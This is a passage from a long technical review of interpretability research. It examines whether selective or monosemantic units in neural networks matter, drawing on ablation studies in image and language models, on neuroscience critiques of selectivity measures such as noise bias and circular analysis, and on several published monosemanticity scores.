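| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | up from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
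| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut about 2.5-fold | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut about 20-fold | down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | cut 5-fold | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | cut 10-fold | down about 1 point |

Raising selectivity hurt accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest setting Leavitt and Morcos tried. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25 percent. In ResNet20, strong settings also left many units permanently at zero, which could have explained the drop in accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos switched to a version of the unit that cannot get stuck at zero, and accuracy still fell. They also ruled out that the selectivity index had risen only because units were inactive on most images.

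### Did selectivity move to combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the penalty and stay selective by spreading each selective response over many units. Each unit would then have a low index, but a weighted sum of the units would still respond to one class. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

They first used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how different two networks' activations are while ignoring differences that a rotation or other invertible linear change could undo. If the penalty had only rotated the selective directions, a penalized network should have been about as close to an ordinary network as to another penalized one. Instead, penalized networks were farther from ordinary networks than from each other at nearly every setting of the penalty in ResNet18 and at every setting in ResNet20.

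They then searched directly for the most selective combinations of units, requiring the combinations to be at right angles to one another. The selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew stronger. The search subtracted each combination's lowest value before computing the index, so the drop was not just caused by adding a constant to the activations.

These checks make a simple rotation unlikely, but they leave other possibilities. Recoverable selectivity hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which are most closely linked to the classes. Leavitt and Morcos call the search result an upper bound, but a better search might find more selectivity. For example, if the layer holds features in superposition, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so the search could miss some of them. The penalized units may also still carry plenty of class information despite their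 low index.

The experiment shows that these networks can classify images well with much less selectivity than they normally learn, but an ordinary network may still depend on its selective units. For example, Zhou and colleagues' bed unit could be essential to its network even if a network trained with the penalty would have recognized bedrooms without one. The accuracy gain on Tiny ImageNet is also hard to interpret, because an extra penalty can reduce overfitting in ways unrelated to the property it targets.

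Leavitt and Morcos point out that they tested only image classifiers and only selectivity for classes. Selectivity for simpler features may matter differently. They cite a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that removing units tuned to the orientation of edges did more harm than removing less tuned ones.

### The sentiment neuron and other language units

Early studies of language networks also disagreed. In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict the text of reviews. The neuron's activation alone could predict whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a sentiment classifier did almost as well without this neuron, and sometimes better. A classifier that used 100 random neurons outperformed one that used the sentiment neuron. They also found that the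 network's final state, which contains the neuron, was especially sensitive to the end of the text.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons in translation and language models by how much a classifier relied on them to identify linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Removing the top-ranked neurons hurt the classifier's performance more than removing the bottom-ranked ones. Leavitt and Morcos found this hard to reconcile with the sentiment neuron result, but redundancy could explain the difference. Dalvi and colleagues removed large groups of neurons, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest removed only one, and other neurons may have carried the same information. Both results concern separate classifiers that read the network's activations, so neither shows whether the network itself used the neurons to produce text.

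*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* later found that a single direction captures most of the sentiment information in a range of models, and that changing activations along this direction affects the output. A direction combines many units, so a model can depend on sentiment without depending on any one sentiment neuron.

High activation is also a poor guide to importance. In *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan studied a convolutional network that rated the sentiment of sentences. A filter's activation had only a 0.19 correlation with the effect of removing it. For most inputs, some filters pushed the prediction up while others pushed it down.

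### Tests on recent language models

Newer experiments have found specific effects like those in Zhou and colleagues' image networks. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested SAE latents in GPT-2, an older language model, on prompts where the model has to work out which of two people is receiving something. Each latent fired most strongly when one particular name was the right answer. Before any latent was removed, the model's preference for the right name averaged 3.71 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Removing one of the ten most selective latents reduced this preference by an average of 0.67 logits when the right answer was the name that latent fired most strongly for, and had almost no effect on other prompts.

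Removing fifteen of these latents at once left 98 percent of the answers correct, and the study concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it. But if each latent matters only for its own name, removing fifteen may remove only one or two that are relevant to any given prompt. Testing whether the latents are redundant would require removing several for the same name.

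An overall score can hide such effects in language models too. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons selective for roles such as "agent", the person or thing that performs an action. This raised the overall F1 score of the largest model tabulated from 5.4 to 11.2 percent. Agents made up only 21 percent of the test examples, so the overall score mostly reflects other roles. The study attributes the gain to interference between roles. The scores are very low and come from a single run, so the size of the gain may not mean much.

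Other studies compare selected neurons with random ones. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons associated with syntax and found an accuracy loss of about 3 percent at most in its standard condition. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) examined models that judge from recorded speech whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. It tested 24 sets of neurons linked to this judgment, each containing about 0.5 percent of the neurons in the part of the model studied. Only seven sets shifted decisions significantly more than random sets of the same size from the same layers, but some of those effects were large. Removing one set reversed 88 percent of the correct "not impaired" judgments, compared with 16 percent for random sets. The study also compared its strongest sets with equally active neurons, because removing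 a very active neuron may disrupt the model regardless of what that neuron responds to.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports that removing the Rosetta neurons sharply degrades a model's performance. These neurons are more selective than the rest, but they also have counterparts in other models, so selectivity may not be what makes them important. The same study found a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that identified JavaScript in a collection of code with an F1 score of 0.98. A researcher could use this neuron to detect JavaScript very accurately, but its F1 score doesn't show that Pythia relies on it.

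Many recent studies choose neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead of by what they respond to. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task this way, then removed them while the model did a different task, because testing on the original task would be circular. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared setting ablated neurons to zero with setting them to their average values. For groups chosen by estimated effect, the two methods gave strongly correlated accuracy losses. This agreement may not hold everywhere, because Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in their image networks.

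### Single neurons and groups

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that a few neurons in each layer can account for much of an effect. Removing the two to four top-ranked neurons per layer sharply reduced a score for the emotion a model was expressing, and removing up to 128 per layer lowered it only slightly more. The score measures activity along an emotion direction inside the model, so it doesn't directly show how much emotion disappeared from the text.

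Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, reached a different result for mathematical reasoning. He measured how much removing neurons worsened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's prediction of its own reasoning text. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that he estimated rounding error alone could produce. When he ranked individual neurons separately on two halves of the data, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

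Mishra argues that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons that he examined, the individual effects added up to an apparent improvement, but removing the whole group made predictions worse in 45 of them. Measurement error could also explain this, because a small bias can accumulate when adding up 100 effects that are each too small to measure. His estimates of single-neuron effects were approximate too, with a rank correlation of 0.65 with actual ablation.

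Larger components can matter a great deal on their own. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and the same model's accuracy on school math problems fell from 60.4 to 2.6 percent. He draws no conclusion from this, partly because removing one of only three randomly chosen heads in a larger model lowered accuracy by 45 points.

Mishra also tested whether neurons specific to reasoning matter more than neurons that are important in general. He scored specificity by subtracting a neuron's contribution to other text from its contribution to reasoning. Removing the top 1 percent by this score raised the loss on reasoning text by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1 percent by contribution to reasoning alone. The second group had an advantage because he had selected it for the same kind of effect he then measured. Removing random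 groups of up to 10 percent of the neurons raised the loss by at most 0.085.

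## What neuroscience learned from measuring selectivity

Neuroscientists measured the selectivity of single cells for decades before anyone asked whether an image classifier needs its selective units. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and later studies described cells and brain regions that seemed to prefer faces, places or tools. Critics have shown that random noise, the choice of stimuli and the way researchers pick cells can each make a cell look more selective than it is. They have also questioned whether a cell's selectivity reveals its function.

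### Stimuli missing from the test

An experiment can reveal a preference only for something it includes. Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, demonstrated this using an artificial network in place of a brain. They trained a small network to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, then treated its output unit for trucks as a neuron with an unknown preference. When they tested the unit on all ten classes, trucks had a regression coefficient of 0.55 and explained 61 percent of the variance in its response. When they left out trucks, the unit appeared to prefer automobiles, which had a coefficient of 0.21 and explained 30 percent of the variance.

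Both results were statistically significant and described the data accurately. The unit responds more to automobiles than to birds or ships. But a researcher who had not shown it trucks would have called it an automobile unit, and could not have detected the mistake from the results.

Testing a unit on more pictures of the same kind does not always show whether its label is right. Bae and colleagues added the logos of two veterinary hospitals to a network's pictures of cats and dogs. The network's accuracy at telling the animals apart rose from 38 to 78 percent, but the pixels that drove its cat and dog units were mainly those of the logos. More cats with logos would still have supported the label "cat unit", which only cats without logos could have refuted. Bae and colleagues cite a similar case from the sensory cortex, where researchers often identify pain-related neurons by comparing responses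 to a brush stroke and a pinch from forceps. Most of the neurons that seemed to respond to pain turned out to be selective for the texture of the object.

*Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of research on brain regions that seem to specialize in faces, bodies, scenes or tools. Researchers usually locate a face region with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, by comparing the response to faces with the response to one or a few other categories. Comparing only two categories gives two averages, and either a sharp boundary or a smooth gradient could produce a gap between them.

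Ritchie and colleagues illustrated this with scans from a face-selective region of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Nine face concepts produced a much stronger response than nine object concepts. But when they ranked all 720 concepts in the dataset by response, the responses declined smoothly, with no sudden drop. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included some faces, but also animals and body parts. They suggest that the region responds to things that matter for social interaction, and that its response may change with what the viewer is trying to do.

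The smooth curve is weaker evidence against a specialized face region than it may look, because animals have faces too, and a perfect face detector would respond to many pictures of them. Functional MRI also averages over many neurons, which can blur sharp preferences in individual cells. The responses to body parts are harder to explain this way.

Defenders of specialized regions have other evidence, much of which Ritchie and colleagues accept. Face regions appear in similar places in different people and across many experimental designs. Researchers who analyzed responses to thousands of natural photographs, without choosing categories in advance, again found a pattern that matched the face regions, and another for food. There is also causal evidence from magnetic or electrical stimulation, which can disrupt the response to a region's preferred category, and from brain damage, which leaves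 some people with prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognizing faces.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that the stimulation studies also tested only a few categories. When researchers systematically tested people with prosopagnosia on other objects, problems limited to faces were the exception. This is a good reply to the claim that a region serves only faces, but a much weaker one to the claim that the region is needed for faces, because damage that impairs recognition of both faces and cars still impairs recognition of faces.

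Recordings from single neurons suggest that a category label can also mislead because a neuron can respond to how a picture looks rather than to its category. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* analyzed 874 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of surgical patients who looked at 500 photographs from 50 categories. The study classed 121 neurons as category-selective, and 82 of these responded to more than one category. For 45 of the 82, the preferred categories were close together on a map of visual similarity built from an image network's activations. One photograph labeled "apple" showed an indoor scene and so lay among the chairs on this map. A neuron that responded mostly to chairs also responded to that photograph.

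### Noise that looks like tuning

Even with the right stimuli, noise can produce a high score. Many visual neurons respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle, and researchers often measure this preference with an orientation index:

orientation index = (R_pref − R_orth) / R_pref

R_pref is the response at the preferred orientation, and R_orth is the response at right angles to it. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, simulated a neuron that responded equally to every orientation, with ten noisy trials for each direction of movement. Its true orientation selectivity index was 0, but its measured index was 0.58. The error was much smaller for a strongly tuned neuron, whose true index was 0.77 and measured index was 0.83.

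The index is biased upward because the researcher defines the preferred orientation as the one with the highest measured response. If a neuron has no preference, noise determines which orientation that is. The highest of eight equally noisy averages will lie about 1.4 standard errors above the true value, while the average at right angles to it has no such upward bias.

Noise alone can give a cell with weak responses a high selectivity index. This mattered less when researchers recorded from one cell at a time. They often moved the electrode until they found a cell that responded well to a test stimulus, so most of the cells they measured had clear tuning. Newer imaging methods record every cell in view, including many with weak responses. Researchers who score every unit in a neural network face the same problem.

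Mazurek and colleagues recommend a measure that uses the responses at all orientations:

L = |Σ R(θ)e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

Here R(θ) is the response at orientation θ. The formula turns each response into an arrow whose length is the response's strength and whose direction is twice the stimulus angle. Doubling the angle makes the arrows for perpendicular orientations point in opposite directions, so they cancel when the responses are equal. L is therefore 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all orientations and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. In simulations with heavy noise, untuned neurons had orientation indices of up to about 0.5, but their L stayed close to 0.

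L has drawbacks too. It falls when a neuron responds to a wider range of orientations, so it mixes the strength of a preference with its width. It also can't be negative, so noise still pushes it slightly above 0 on average. Mazurek and colleagues therefore test for tuning on the arrows themselves, which average to zero when a neuron has no preference. In *Commentary: Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, Tzvetanov (2016) welcomed their criticism of the index and argued that physiologists should report a cell's tuning characteristics first.

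The class selectivity index for networks is also calculated from a maximum, so it has the same bias. For example, a unit might fire at a fixed strength on a random 1 percent of the images in a test set with 1,000 classes of 50 images each. Its firing is unrelated to class, but by chance it will usually fire on four images from some class. Its average response to that class is about eight times its average for the other classes, which gives an index of about 0.78.

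### Shuffled data and unequal observation times

Researchers can check for this kind of error by computing the score on shuffled data. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Inference of the Encoding of Task States by Individual Neurons*, did this for 692 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of eight mice. The mice explored a raised circular track with two walled sections and two open ones, which mice tend to avoid. The researchers recorded neural activity by calcium imaging, in which cells light up for a few seconds after they fire. They then computed

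index = (open − closed) / (open + closed)

where "open" and "closed" are a neuron's average activity in the two kinds of section.

Mice spend more time in the closed sections, so the average for the open sections is noisier. Consider a neuron that produces one calcium event a minute on average, wherever the mouse is. If the mouse spends 4 minutes in the open sections and 16 in the closed ones, we expect four events in the open, but two or six would not be unusual. If the neuron produces one event a minute in the closed sections, two events in the open give an index of −0.33 and six give 0.20. About 2 percent of such neurons would have no events in the open and would score −1.

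Huang and colleagues shuffled each neuron's activity 1,000 times and recomputed the index after each shuffle. They called a neuron selective only if its real index fell outside the middle 95 percent of the shuffled values. Shuffling preserves the split between open and closed time, so the shuffled values show how large an index that split could produce by chance. About 35 of 692 unselective neurons would still pass a perfectly calibrated test at this threshold.

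The analysis involved several other choices, and Huang and colleagues tried 120 combinations of them. The table shows how much each choice affected whether they labeled a neuron open-selective, closed-selective or unselective.

| Choice | Options | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neural signal | Continuous light trace, separate events, or events smoothed over 2 or 4 seconds | Large, mainly for the continuous trace |
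| Position of the mouse | Center of the head or of the body | Large |
| Shuffling | Four methods | Large |
| Observation time | Matched between sections or unmatched | Medium |
| Time bins | 50 milliseconds or 1 second | Small |

Only 3.2 percent of the pairs of combinations reliably gave more than 90 percent of the neurons the same label. About three quarters of the pairs did not reliably give the same label to more than 80 percent.

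The shuffling method matters because it determines how much selectivity is expected by chance. A neuron may be active in bursts, and a mouse may stay in one section for a while, so a burst can overlap with a visit by chance. Scrambling the time points breaks up the bursts and removes this kind of overlap from the shuffled data. The range of shuffled values may then be too narrow, and too many neurons will look selective. Sliding the whole recording in time relative to the mouse's movements keeps the bursts but randomizes the data less.

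Huang and colleagues recommend scrambling the events and leaving the observation times unmatched. They chose this setting partly because it correctly labeled all 33 "template" neurons, whose preferences seemed obvious. But they had picked these neurons because the normalized difference in activity between the sections was either above 0.85 or at most 0.05. That difference is essentially the index itself, so the test shows that the setting handles extreme values correctly but provides little evidence about the other 659 neurons, many of which are harder to classify.

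### Selecting and measuring on the same data

A researcher who selects cells because they show an effect, and then measures the effect on the same data, will overestimate it. The selection favors cells in which noise happened to exaggerate the effect, and the measurement includes that same noise. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed how large the error can be. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to select voxels (small cubes of the scanned brain) that responded differently between any two conditions. They then split the scans in half, trained a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified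 both which judgment people were making and the type of object with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The same procedure did equally well on random numbers. Although the classifier's training and test data were separate, the voxel selection had used both, so it favored voxels whose noise happened to match across the two sets. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 percent and stayed significant. The original voxel selection had therefore inflated a real effect of object type and produced a false effect of task.

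Circular selection can also distort the response profile of a region that researchers have located correctly. In a second test, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The response to A appeared significantly stronger in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about 5 expected from a valid test.

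They also checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Circularity, which they called "the error that beautifies results", tends to make data appear to fit the hypothesis better. They did not conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, since the distortion could be small or affect only a side result.

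*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) gives an example with single neurons. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on firing rates, so they divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The less active neurons then seem to fire faster after treatment, and the more active ones slower. Some neurons were in the low group only because of a chance dip in the first measurement, and would have returned to normal without any treatment.

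The same thing happens when researchers pick the best-scoring parts of a network. If 10,000 latents all have a true score of 0.5, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ten highest scores will average about 0.84. The same ten latents will average about 0.5 on new data.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a broader form of circularity, in which researchers present a consequence of known facts as a new discovery. He estimates that it affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. Separate test data do not solve this problem, because the known facts hold there too. He proposes building those facts into a benchmark model and testing whether the proposed discovery explains anything more.

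### From tuning to function

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) applied a similar test to cells that respond to an animal's location or orientation. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. Many neuroscientists believe these cells help animals navigate. The paper examined whether such cells would also appear in a system that had never learned to navigate.

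In one study, researchers took pictures of a virtual room from 289 positions, facing 24 directions at each, and ran them through networks built for object recognition. Many units met published criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, including some in untrained networks with random weights. A linear regression on the units' activations could also predict the viewer's position.

They then removed the units that looked most like place cells and fitted the regression again. Its predictions got only slightly worse, about as much as when they removed the same number of randomly chosen units. Removing the units with the largest regression weights made the predictions worse than either of these did. In these networks, a unit's resemblance to a place cell was therefore a poor guide to how much it contributed to predicting position.

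Two of the three reviewers for the journal *eLife* thought the conclusions went too far. They pointed out that place and direction cells in rodents keep working in the dark, whereas the network's units depend entirely on what is in view. Most of the tuned units also responded to direction, and some supposed border cells seemed to respond to the sight of a wall from a certain angle. One reviewer argued that reading position from many units is not the same as navigating, and that Luo and colleagues had ignored experiments that manipulated place cells directly. Luo and colleagues answered that they had meant only to provide a null model that claims about special cell types should have to beat, not to model the brain.

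The networks are useful as a null model because they show that a cell can meet the usual criteria for a place cell without being part of a navigation system. To show that real place cells are unnecessary, Luo and colleagues would need evidence from brains, including evidence that real cells are no better tuned than the units in their networks.

The remaining reviewer found the case against special cell types convincing, but noted that the study did not cover grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across an area. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) interpret these cells as an accurate code for path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. A network that processes one picture at a time has no movements to add up, so it may be a poor null model for grid cells.

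### Mixed selectivity and unselective cells

Cells without clear tuning can also carry information. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to mixtures of task aspects. The researchers could still decode each aspect from the whole population after eliminating individual neurons' selectivity for it.

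For example, a monkey might see an object that is red or green, on the left or on the right. Neuron X fires for red objects on the left and green objects on the right. Neuron Y fires for anything on the left.

| Object | Neuron X | Neuron Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red, left | fires | fires |
| Red, right | silent | silent |
| Green, left | silent | fires |
| Green, right | fires | silent |

If the four cases are equally common, each neuron fires for half of the red objects and half of the green ones, so both have a color selectivity of zero. But the object is red whenever both neurons fire or neither does, and green whenever only one fires. Amjad and colleagues described the same arrangement for units in artificial networks.

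Neuron X is an example of nonlinear mixed selectivity, because its response depends on the combination of color and position. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity would add one fixed amount to its response for red and another for left. If the monkey has to respond to red on the left and green on the right, a downstream cell can copy neuron X's response, but no weighted sum of linear neurons could separate those two cases from the others. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) reports that recordings have shown only a little linear mixing. The review also describes the mixture as varying continuously from cell to cell, so there may be no natural cutoff between selective and unselective neurons.

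A neuron that responds to nothing in the experiment can still make a population more informative. Suppose neuron A's response is a signal, either 0 or 1, plus noise that it shares with neuron B. Neuron B carries no signal, so it has no selectivity. The shared noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each neuron adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Neuron A alone has a d′ of 0.96. Subtracting B's response from A's cancels the shared noise and raises d′ to about 2.4, but a researcher who kept only the selective neurons would discard B and lose this improvement.

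Selective cells may still be important. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, the 121 category-selective neurons accounted for most of the ability to decode an object's category from the population. That comparison somewhat favors these neurons, because the researchers had selected them for responding differently to different categories. Decoding also shows only that the information is available to the researcher, and the brain may not read it the same way.

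### Applying these lessons to networks

Some of the difficulties are specific to brains. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that researchers can record every unit of an artificial network on any input. They also know all its weights and its training history, and they can remove a single unit precisely, which is still hard to do in a living brain. A network normally gives the same activation each time it processes the same input, so researchers don't need to average over repeated trials. They also don't have to infer activity from a slow light signal or work within the observation times a mouse allows.

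Sampling error remains because a score depends on which inputs the researcher used. The 0.78 index for a random unit came entirely from the choice of 50 images per class. Recording every unit also produces more chance findings. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would flag about 6,500 even if none had a real preference. Circular analysis is as misleading in networks as in brains, but it is much easier to avoid. A neuroscientist may need new patients or animals for an independent test, while a network researcher can usually run the model on more text or images.

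The truck unit's problem applies fully to language models, and may be worse there, because the range of possible texts is far larger than any test set. For example, if researchers test a latent only on honest and deceptive conversations, they may label it "deception" even though it responds more strongly to secrecy of any kind, such as planning a surprise party. They can search millions of passages for a better explanation, but they still have to recognize it.

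Researchers have less excuse for inferring a unit's function from its tuning in an artificial network than in a brain, because they can change the unit and measure the result. The result is also easier to interpret than the effects of a brain injury, because an injury may damage several areas at once and the rest of the brain may adapt to it. A network's weights stay fixed when a researcher removes a unit. But other units may already carry the same information, as in the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied, so removing one unit at a time can miss what they do together.

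## Scores for monosemanticity

A selectivity index compares a unit's responses to categories that a researcher chose in advance. A monosemanticity score is meant to be broader, measuring whether everything that makes a unit fire belongs to one concept. Researchers disagree about how to judge this, and *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five criteria in use. They require that the inputs activating a unit resemble one another, that the unit reliably detect one concept, that a short description cover its behavior, that it have only one causal role, or that nobody can break it into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another.

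The published scores also need different inputs. One needs a complete list of the true features, another needs human labels, and a third needs only the unit's own activations.

### When the true features are known

The simplest score comes from toy models. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built artificial inputs from 512 features, compressed them into 64 numbers, and trained small networks to recover the features. Because they had made the features themselves, they could switch them on one at a time and compute, for each neuron i,

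r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j)))

Here h_i(F_j) is the neuron's activation when only feature j is present, at full strength. The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. The ratio is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single feature, 0.5 for one that responds equally to two, and about 0.002 for one that responds equally to all 512. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if its ratio exceeded 0.999. They described the ratio as a "rough measure" and the cutoff as arbitrary.

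This ratio is much stricter than the class selectivity index because it adds up the responses to the other features instead of averaging them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for the feature that activates it most and 0.01 for each of the other 511. Its selectivity index is 0.98, but its ratio is 1/(1 + 5.11) = 0.16.

Testing one feature at a time can miss responses to combinations. For example, a neuron might add feature A at full weight and features B and C at weight 0.4 each, subtract 0.5, and output the result if it is positive. It would fire on A alone but not on B or C alone, so its ratio would be 1, but it would also fire when B and C appear together without A. This could happen in the networks, because their training inputs contained about eight features at once on average and their monosemantic neurons did subtract a constant in this way.

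A score separate from the loss is useful because toy networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one of them, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron above the cutoff. But the ratio requires a list of true features, which nobody has for a language model or an image model.

### Labels and a classifier

Human labels can stand in for that list. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, starts from a labeled concept and measures how well a single latent isolates it. The calculation has three parts:

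1. Train a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, to detect the concept from the most useful latent alone. Its accuracy is a₀.
2. Remove that latent and train again. If accuracy hardly falls, other latents carry the same information, and the "local" part of the score is low.
3. Let the tree use more and more latents, and record each accuracy aₙ. If accuracy rises a lot, the first latent held only part of the concept, and the "global" part is low.

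The final formulas are

global = 1 − average of (aₙ − a₀)

FMS = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

with the global part limited to values between 0 and 1. For example, a latent with an accuracy of 0.90, a local part of 0.2 and an average accuracy of 0.94 for the larger trees has a global part of 0.96 and a score of 0.52.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because even a dictionary that has learned nothing scores above 0. If half the test examples contain the concept, a tree with useless latents has an accuracy of 0.5. Removing or adding latents doesn't change the accuracy, so the local part is 0, the global part is 1, and the score is 0.25. The code from Härle and colleagues uses plain accuracy, so this baseline also depends on how common the concept is. If only 10 percent of examples contain it, a tree that always predicts "no" has an accuracy of 0.9, which gives a score of 0.45.

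FMS is also a score for a concept and a latent together. A latent that fires on both cats and cars could score well for "cat" if the test set contained few cars. The same problem arose when Bae and colleagues left out the trucks, which made the truck unit look like an automobile unit.

### A score computed from activations alone

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, wanted a score cheap enough to compute while a network trains. Earlier studies had observed that monosemantic neurons become rarer as models grow, so they tried to find these neurons in smaller models and suppress them, in the hope of improving performance. Their score compares a neuron's activation a on one input with its mean ā and variance S² over many inputs:

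φ = (a − ā)² / S²

φ is high when an input activates a neuron far more than usual. If a neuron's activation is 10 on 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, φ is 99 when it fires and about 0.01 otherwise. The average of φ over all inputs is 1 for every neuron, so only the peaks of φ can distinguish one neuron from another.

This score, like excess kurtosis (the average of φ² minus 3), measures how rare and extreme a neuron's responses are, regardless of what the inputs contain. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, later acknowledged that the score had lacked validation, and they tested it on the Pythia language models.

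*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, by Yan, Xiang and colleagues, recommends the opposite, that training should encourage monosemanticity. It approaches monosemanticity through decorrelation, meaning that different units' activations should vary independently, so the two groups disagree partly because they are considering different quantities. A neuron that fires on a random 1 percent of inputs would look monosemantic by either standard.

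### Similarity of the images that activate a unit

A score can take account of content without labels if another model judges which inputs are alike. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They studied image models such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and defined a MonoSemanticity score in four steps:

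1. Run a large set of images through the model and record the unit's activation on each.
2. Rescale these activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result ãₙ for image n.
3. Run the same images through a separate image encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. For each pair of images, compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
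4. Average the similarities, giving each pair a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations.

In symbols, with both sums taken over all pairs of different images,

MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

To test whether people agreed with the score, Pach and colleagues showed online workers the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 pairs of units, the majority chose the higher-scoring unit in 82.8 percent of pairs. Agreement was 57 percent when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100 percent when they differed by more than 0.8.

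The study is good evidence that a large gap in the score corresponds to a visible difference between the top images. It provides no evidence about weaker activations, because the workers never saw the images that produced them. All 16 images they saw for a latent could be of parrots, even if the latent also fired more weakly on thousands of unrelated pictures. A high score also doesn't guarantee a precise effect on the output. When Pach and colleagues steered a model that describes images, a latent for golden retrievers could make the model mention dogs of any kind, and some latents had no clear effect.

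The paper's main comparison is between SAE latents and the original neurons of CLIP. Pach and colleagues report that the neurons averaged about 0.01 in every layer they tested, and the scores hardly varied between neurons. The averages for SAE latents ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. But the neurons' low scores may have more to do with where the scale's zero point is than with what the neurons respond to.

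Suppose a neuron's activation, after rescaling, is 0.9 on 500 pictures of dogs and 0.5 on 49,500 other pictures, and that similarity is 0.5 between two dog pictures and 0.01 between any other pair. Dog pairs make up only 0.03 percent of the total weight, so the neuron scores 0.0102, although all its top images show dogs. Subtracting 0.5 from every activation leaves the neuron active only on dogs and raises its score to 0.50. An SAE latent is zero on most images by design, while an ordinary neuron usually isn't, so part of the gap between 0.01 and 0.23 reflects sparsity.

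The score also varies with how sparse the SAE is. When Pach and colleagues allowed about 50 active latents per image, the average score was 0.07 and the SAE explained 75 percent of the variance in the model's activations. With one active latent per image, the average rose to 0.37, but the SAE explained 31 percent of the variance. They chose 20 active latents as a compromise.

### How the encoder raises the score

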